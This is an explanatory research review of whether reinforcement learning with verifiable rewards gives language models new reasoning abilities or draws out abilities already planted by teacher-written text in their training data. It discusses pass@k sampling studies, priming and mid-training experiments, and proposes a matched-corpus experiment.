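Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, worked with ordinary published models and changed how likely each was to produce one particular output. In the simplest case the output was a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the quotation, trained another copy to avoid it, and left a third alone. All three then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded the exact quotation. The chance of producing it changed as follows:

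| Model | Unmodified copy, before → after | Copy trained on the quotation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. A difference of a few percentage points at the start can therefore decide the outcome. In a group of 16 samples, a model with a 3.52% chance of success per sample succeeds at least once 44% of the time, compared with 5% for a model with a 0.31% chance.

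They repeated the test with an AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$, which leads to the answer, 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got this right in 3.9% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to 10.2%. A copy that had first trained on the correct solution started at 26.6% and reached 85.9%. The same reinforcement learning added about 6 points to the original model and 59 to the copy, and only the earlier training text differed.

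This fits hidden distillation, but it fits contamination equally well, since the second copy had trained on the test problem itself.

A more informative reward could make up for the missing text. When Clay and colleagues had a language model judge the working and give partial credit for five key steps, the unmodified model reached 92.2%. But someone has to know a solution to write down its key steps, so this reward gave the model some information about the method. A program that checks only the final number gives no such information, so success depends more on what the base model learned earlier.

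In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when the researchers rewarded it at random on 100 mathematics questions. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, it improved very little on MATH and got worse on AMC. The two sets of prompts differed in both size and subject, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. An instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, although its training had included a lot of teacher-written mathematics.

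### Backtracking and checking in the game of Countdown

A model can also lack a reasoning habit, such as checking a result, rather than a particular answer. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.

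The base models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Even before training, Qwen was much more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backwards from the target.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed these habits, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions. After priming on text that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Llama stayed at 30 to 35% after priming on empty reasoning or on placeholder text as long as Claude's solutions, so longer answers alone weren't enough.

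In another test, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama only on Claude's solutions that showed the right habits but reached the wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as when they had primed it on correct solutions. Llama therefore learned from this text how to search for answers, not the answers themselves, and reinforcement learning made that search successful.

Llama gained little from reinforcement learning before priming, which was open distillation from a stronger model, and gained a lot after it. If the same solutions had been in Llama's pretraining corpus, a researcher unaware of them could easily have concluded that the behaviors originated in reinforcement learning. However, trial and error helps more in Countdown than in most mathematics, and any text with enough backtracking might have had the same effect.

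A further experiment used text closer to pretraining data. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B to look for the four habits in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and checking were uncommon in a sample of 200,000 documents. The researchers assembled one set of pages with the habits and another with almost none, and used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. They continued pretraining Llama on one set or the other, then applied the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. The version trained on the set with the habits matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the other improved only a little.

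Qwen wrote both sets, so training on a teacher's text was evidently not enough. The text also had to contain the habits, which came from the original web pages, most of which people presumably wrote. The experiment did not include a third version of Llama trained on the original pages with the habits, before Qwen rewrote them, so we can't tell whether the rewriting contributed anything.

Qwen2.5's general corpus was about two million times as large as either set, so a developer could easily overlook a set this small when describing a corpus.

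### Turning Llama into a model that responds like Qwen

*OctoThinker* describes a larger attempt to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model Llama-3.2-3B, it learned to box an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B's answers grew longer at a reasonable pace, and its scores rose.

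They then gave copies of Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different mathematical text, followed by the same reinforcement learning:

| Mid-training text | Origin | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus | Filtered web pages | Slight improvement, with the same repetition |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | Web pages refined by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Large improvement |
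| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short solutions | Refined web pages, plus questions and answers based on web documents | No better than the web pages alone |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long solutions | Refined web pages, plus reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Further improvement, but unstable training |

The first two rows are close to the comparison needed to test for hidden distillation. Both copies trained on the same number of tokens of mathematical web text, but a larger Llama model had rewritten the text for only one of them. That copy was only slightly better before reinforcement learning but far better afterwards. A difference in general ability large enough to explain the later gap should have shown up before reinforcement learning.

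Besides the rewriting, the two collections came from different selections of web pages, and the researchers had chosen the pages for MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max with their own classifier. FineMath-4plus also has fewer than 10 billion tokens, so the copy of Llama trained on it went through the collection about twice, while the other copy was trained on less than a third of the much larger MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max. Better pages or more variety could account for part of the result.

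Another comparison also separates the starting score from the later gain. The researchers extended mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max to 100 billion tokens and ran reinforcement learning from three points along the way. The models at 70 billion and 100 billion tokens had similar scores beforehand, but the second did better after reinforcement learning. Something in those last 30 billion tokens prepared the model in a way that ordinary tests missed. (OLMo 2's pretraining checkpoints showed a similar pattern on web text.)

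For their final models, the researchers used 200 billion tokens of mostly refined web pages, then 20 billion tokens with more worked solutions. They made three versions, with long solutions, short solutions or both. The long solutions came from DeepSeek models and made up 30% of the last stage for the first version. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions averaged 23.5% on four main tests, compared with 25.5% for the version with short solutions and 27.3% for the mixture. After reinforcement learning, it scored slightly higher than both and about the same as Qwen2.5-3B.

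A Llama model came to respond like a Qwen model after training on text that stronger models had written or rewritten. This supports the idea that Qwen's own teacher-written text helps explain its behaviour, but it doesn't show that Llama needed a teacher to respond this way. The researchers' list of future work includes mid-training without distillation from strong reasoning models and trying to separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of its content.

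### Reasoning data from the beginning of pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) added reasoning text to pretraining. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general corpus. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from question-and-answer collections with worked reasoning. After pretraining, the model trained only on the general corpus averaged 47.2% on two mathematics tests, and the best of the other three averaged 75.6%.

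All the models were then fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The researchers used GRPO for reinforcement learning on two of them, the general model and the one with the broadest mixture of reasoning text. After this training, the general model averaged 37.9% over eight tests and the other model averaged 56.7%. On AIME 2024, they scored 12.3% and 45.2%, respectively.

The main reasoning collection had 336 billion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes another model trained on the collection, reports that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote the text. The collection's licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on it to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licence terms. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes in more detail how NVIDIA made such text. The company started from 88,600 questions, some from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and had Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 write similar,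 harder and more varied ones, with solutions. Akter and colleagues compared the newly pretrained models on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, so part of the early lead may reflect practice on very similar problems.

The control probably also included teacher-written text. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, Qwen3 had rephrased some of the web pages in NVIDIA's general corpus, and Phi-4 had cleaned up the mathematical pages. The experiment therefore probably compares a lot of teacher-written reasoning with a smaller amount of other model-written text.

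In Akter and colleagues' mathematics results, the advantage of early reasoning data did not grow during reinforcement learning, although they describe it as growing at each stage of post-training. Averaged over the same four tests, the model with reasoning data scored 64.7% before reinforcement learning and 64.8% after it, while the control rose from 42.8% to 46.1%. The gap therefore narrowed from 21.9 to 18.7 percentage points. Another table in the paper gives the control a lower starting score, which would make its gain larger.

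That is the opposite of what hidden distillation predicts, but the test is weak because both models had just trained on millions of reasoning examples from strong teachers, and the reinforcement learning that followed was brief. The experiment is good evidence that teacher-written text in pretraining can have effects that later fine-tuning doesn't erase. Doubling the control's fine-tuning raised its average from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data.

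### Solutions by the model itself

If preparation for reinforcement learning depends on a teacher's knowledge, a model's own solutions should prepare it poorly. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. They had the model solve about 7,000 GSM8K problems in up to 64 ways each, using strategies from the mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or solving a simpler problem first. For each strategy, they sampled 128 solutions, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the one that a separate model scored highest for following the strategy. They then trained the model on the selected solutions before reinforcement learning.

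Across six sets of competition problems, average pass@64 was 44.2% after reinforcement learning alone and 48.1% when the model had first trained on 16 of its own solutions per problem. Variety among the solutions to each problem seems to have mattered. With the total fixed at 7,408 solutions, training on 463 problems solved in 16 ways did about 7% better, in relative terms, than training on 7,408 problems solved once each.

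Another copy of Llama trained on solutions from a teacher, the much larger QwQ-32B, which wrote 16 for each problem. After the same reinforcement learning, the copy trained on its own solutions had a higher pass@64 and did at least as well on single attempts. The teacher's solutions were less varied, and the copy that learned from them became wordy and repetitive. A small model may be unable to make good use of a reasoning model's long solutions, so a teacher with a plainer style might have worked better.

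The result shows that a model can prepare itself for reinforcement learning without text from an outside teacher, though this one had some help from the answer key, the scoring model and worked examples of each strategy. It was also instruction-tuned, so Meta had already trained it on many examples of good responses.

RRV and colleagues' results on training with wrong solutions conflict with those of Gandhi and colleagues. When they trained Llama on varied strategies that ended in wrong answers, it did worse on all six sets than with reinforcement learning alone. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A Countdown player can easily check whether an attempt has reached the target, so the habit of trying again is useful even if the examples never succeed. In a word problem, a wrong answer often comes from a faulty step that looks like any other, and a model trained on the example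 also learns the fault.

### Teacher-written answers before reinforcement learning

The AllSpark Team (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, compared reinforcement learning with and without a teacher's text on a different kind of task. CL-bench has 1,899 questions that a model must answer from a long document, and an answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist. The researchers collected 3,515 public documents and had GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, change names and numbers so that nobody could answer from memory. GLM-5.2 also wrote the questions and checklists. Larger models then wrote the answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune the student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

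| Teacher for fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 16.9% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 22.8% | 24.6% | 1.8 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.8% | 24.5% | 4.7 points |

The teachers' text accounts for most of the improvement in both cases, but most of that improvement appears in the score before reinforcement learning. If a developer had put Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers into a base model's corpus without mentioning them, a later paper would have reported a starting score of 22.8% and credited reinforcement learning with 1.8 points, less than it achieved without the teacher. With GLM-5.2, the same omission would have made reinforcement learning look more effective than it was on its own. Teacher-written text can therefore make the later gain larger or smaller, depending on how much of the text's benefit already appears in the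 starting score.

A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. Kimi K3 had the highest CL-bench score of the three teachers, 27.0%, but the student fine-tuned on its answers scored only 19.7%.

The student, which the paper calls a base model, had almost certainly been through post-training already. It scored 94.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before any of this training. Even the run without a teacher's answers relied on other models, because GLM-5.2 wrote the checklists and a large Qwen model checked whether each answer met them.

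### The matched-corpus experiment

The decisive experiment would compare two base models whose corpora differ only in whether a teacher or people wrote part of the text, but none of the studies described here does this. *OctoThinker* comes closest by comparing filtered web pages with rewritten ones, but it did not use the same pages for both.

One such experiment could start from OLMo 2's last pretraining checkpoint, which had not been trained on any commissioned teacher-written text. Researchers would collect problems with solutions that people published before chatbots were common. They would train one copy of the model on those solutions and another on a teacher model's solutions to the same problems, so that subject and difficulty matched exactly. Length would be harder to match because teacher models tend to spell out every step. Researchers would have to choose between equal numbers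 of problems and equal numbers of tokens, or run both versions.

If the copy trained on the teacher's solutions gained more, the cause could be the knowledge in those solutions or only their spelled-out steps. To tell which, researchers could train a third copy on the human solutions after the student model itself had expanded them into small steps. If this copy gained as much as the one trained on the teacher's solutions, the spelled-out steps would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would also need a fair prompt for each copy, several runs, and problems newer than any of the training text. They could compare mid-training checkpoints with equal accuracy to keep differences in general ability from affecting the result.

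These experiments don't require a large laboratory. *OctoThinker* used a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens for its comparisons, and Gandhi and colleagues needed only 8.3 million tokens to change how Llama responded to reinforcement learning. At 500 tokens per solution, that is fewer than 17,000 solutions, and the training sets of MATH and GSM8K already contain almost 15,000 written by people.

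## Sampling tests of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a base model already has, the base model should produce the same solutions without it, just less often. Researchers can check this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it still never solves problems that the trained model solves, the training probably added new abilities.

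The usual measure is pass@k, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The second term is the chance that $k$ samples drawn without replacement from the $n$ are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is right on average, whereas substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the simpler formula gives results that are too low. For example, with two correct answers among 200 samples, the estimate of pass@100 is 75%, while the simpler formula gives 63%.

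Which model scores better can depend on $k$, as a hypothetical test of ten problems shows. The base model solves each of five easy problems in 40% of its attempts and each of four hard ones in 2%, and it never solves the last one. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the easy problems and 30% on two of the hard ones, but the trained model no longer solves the other two hard ones.

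| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 51.0% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| 35 | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 70.0% |

The trained model is much more useful, since people rarely want to choose from 256 answers. But the base model could already solve every problem the trained model solves.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on many models that other groups had released. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, to the same models after the *SimpleRL-Zoo* researchers had trained them with reinforcement learning. They used six sets of problems, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem.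 Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on all six test sets. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models with especially strong results on AIME 2024, including DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, led their base models by nearly 30 points on that test with a single attempt but fell behind with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems that include images, though the starting models there were instruction-tuned or distilled.

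Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
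|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The model became more accurate on a single attempt while the range of problems it could solve slowly narrowed. But the narrowing is less universal than the paper's summary suggests. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and so were the models Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms. Part of the narrowing comes from less varied output. When the researchers sampled from the trained model more randomly, so that its answers varied as much as the base model's, it solved somewhat more problems but still fewer than the base model.

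With unlimited attempts, a base model would eventually solve any problem, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. According to the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, this has no practical importance. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random would produce a particular 200-token solution about once in $10^{895}$ attempts, whereas the base models needed at most a thousand or so for most problems. However, if a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%, not that it is zero.

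### How distillation widens what a model can solve

Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by R1. It solved clearly more problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, but that the reinforcement learning they tested did not.

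This comparison is uneven because R1's solutions contained far more information than the answer keys used in reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six test sets, while the DAPO copy solved fewer than the base model on four of them. On Minerva Math, the DAPO copy scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned copy 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the DAPO copy scored 55.2% and the fine-tuned copy 66.9%.

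If teacher-written text widens the range of problems a model can solve, and reinforcement learning then concentrates the model on the best part of that range, the reinforcement learning results will reflect the teacher's contribution. Suppose a base model would solve a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and teacher-written pretraining text raises this to once in 50. The share of 16-answer groups with at least one correct answer then rises from 0.16% to 28%, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from. If reinforcement learning then raises the model's success rate from 2% to 90%, a paper can accurately report a gain of 88 percentage points, but the training would have had almost nothing to reinforce without the teacher's text.

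A sampling test on this base model would show that it could already solve the problem, but not whether it learned how from a teacher model, a human textbook or a leaked solution. The evidence on distillation also comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Researchers could measure the effect in pretraining by sampling from OLMo 2's checkpoints before and after it trained on teacher-written mathematics, and from a copy trained on human-written solutions instead.

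Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, carried out the two steps openly. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to 20 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on those solutions before running GRPO. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three test sets, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 226 of 538 cases where a model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the problem became solvable.

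The size of the gain is doubtful, however. Cai and colleagues also selected the problems for reinforcement learning by difficulty, which may account for some of the gain. Their starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had distilled for reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on one attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500. A poor prompt or a limit on answer length could explain such scores. If so, part of what the models learned from the teacher's solutions may have been to finish their answers in the expected form.

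### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model could therefore match the model trained with reinforcement learning at large $k$ without being able to solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues point out that base models also caught up in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

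Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted an answer only if its working was also correct and complete. If $d$ of the $n$ samples pass both checks, the measure becomes

$$1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judge each one several times and checked some of its verdicts themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's trained version of it. The base model caught up as usual when only the final answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 came out after the base model, so leaked problems can't explain that result.

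The trained model's lead over the base model was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Wen and colleagues can't tell whether those problems were easy or whether Qwen had seen them in pretraining. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math.

They also explain how rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the model's solutions are sound, and that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group, GRPO gives sound solutions an average advantage of about 1.46 and faulty ones about −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But this works only if the model already produces some sound solutions, so the explanation is compatible with elicitation.

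The AIME result is harder to explain as elicitation alone, but it depends on the judge. Base models often skip steps, and a judge trained on long, explicit solutions may mark a terse but valid one as incomplete. The two studies also tested different models, and Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few AIME problems. Luck seems to explain some of the base models' late catching up on AIME, but it almost certainly doesn't explain how they catch up in programming.

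### Longer training and rewards for variety

Earlier results hinted that reinforcement learning can add to a model's abilities. Olmo 3's pass@32 rose, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to beat its own best of 16 attempts on generated arithmetic. But 16 or 32 attempts may be too few, since the base model in the invented example above overtakes the trained model only at the 35th attempt.

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), from NVIDIA. Its researchers suggested that earlier runs had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. To keep its answers varied, they penalized drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. According to Tu and colleagues,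 ProRL reported solutions that sampling from the starting model could not reach, with the largest gains where that model had been weakest.

ProRL's starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on R1's solutions. So even if ProRL did add abilities, it added them to a model already distilled from a strong teacher.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's researchers, later retested the ProRL models with far more attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the task. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance could explain some changes in either direction, but not nearly four times as many losses as gains.

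The results varied a lot between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other puzzles, it kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 new solutions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning adds most where pretraining left more to learn.

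Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, found that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. When they continued training with 512 answers per problem instead of 16, mathematics scores began to rise again. More answers make rare solutions easier to find. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a solution 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 does so 40% of the time. According to their theory, an update can also lower the probability of correct options that no answer in the group contained, and this effect shrinks as the group grows. They argue that some apparent limits of RLVR come from sampling too little. But higher scores alone don't show that the model couldn't have produced the new solutions before. When Yue and colleagues increased their groups from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

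Another approach changes what training rewards. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes using pass@k itself as the reward, so that a set of $k$ answers succeeds if any of them is correct. The benefit of a small increase in the success rate $p$ is then proportional to

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 8$, this is about 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and less than a millionth for one that it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore gains almost nothing from improving on easy problems and puts less pressure on the model to drop rare solutions. According to the paper, the model's answers became more varied, which helped its accuracy. But if no answer is correct, this reward also provides no training signal.

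*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and then, if it continues long enough, widens it. Other results don't follow that order. In Yue and colleagues' run, the range was still narrowing at step 450. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw models solve more AIME 2025 and Minerva problems partway through training, then fewer than they had at the start.

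### New combinations of known skills

Experiments with artificial tasks avoid some of these problems because researchers know what the model has seen. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model had to combine facts from memory with facts in the prompt. When fine-tuning had taught the two skills only separately, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the one without it for up to 512 attempts. When fine-tuning had already taught the combination, the model without reinforcement learning caught up. This suggests that reinforcement learning can create a new ability when a model has the component skills but hasn't learned to combine them.

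*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in programming. After training on simulations of moving objects, a small Qwen3 model solved 60–70% of problems that combined features that had appeared only separately in training. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when fine-tuning had included chains of two. It brought no improvement when the fine-tuning data contained no chains, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills.

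*Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) tested models on chains of four text operations, such as rotating a word or shifting its letters. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. A model first given supervised training on composed examples began reinforcement learning at about 40% and reached 50%, with half as many training tokens in total. On an easier version, the scores were 48% and 61%.

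The conflicting results may depend on whether a model ever combines the skills by chance before GRPO training, since GRPO could then reinforce those combinations. The pass@128 gains in Zhang and colleagues' controlled study also came mainly from problems that the base model solved only occasionally. A few pretraining examples that combine the skills, whether written by a teacher model or by people, could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning appears to create a new ability.

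### Much larger training runs

Most of these tests used small models and modest amounts of training. Yue and colleagues' longest training run generated about 460,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero involved generating about 5.3 million answers from a model almost 100 times as large.

A few results come from larger efforts. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron researchers reported that their trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model, another distilled version of R1, had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Among the 14-billion-parameter models that Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested, losses still outnumbered gains, but both were small. One AceReason-Nemotron model gained eight questions and lost 23 out of 2,950. Larger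 starting models already solve more of the questions, which leaves less room for new solutions to show up.

In a NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that Mistral trained with reinforcement learning alone, and said that their conclusion held for models near the frontier. This is the best available evidence on scale, but it covers only one model, and the text of the slides gives no numerical results.

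The most useful comparison for studying hidden distillation would be between DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. Both models are public, the reinforcement learning run was large, and DeepSeek says it deliberately put no synthetic text into the base model's corpus. Yue and colleagues wrote on their website that they were working on this comparison, but their talk did not include it.
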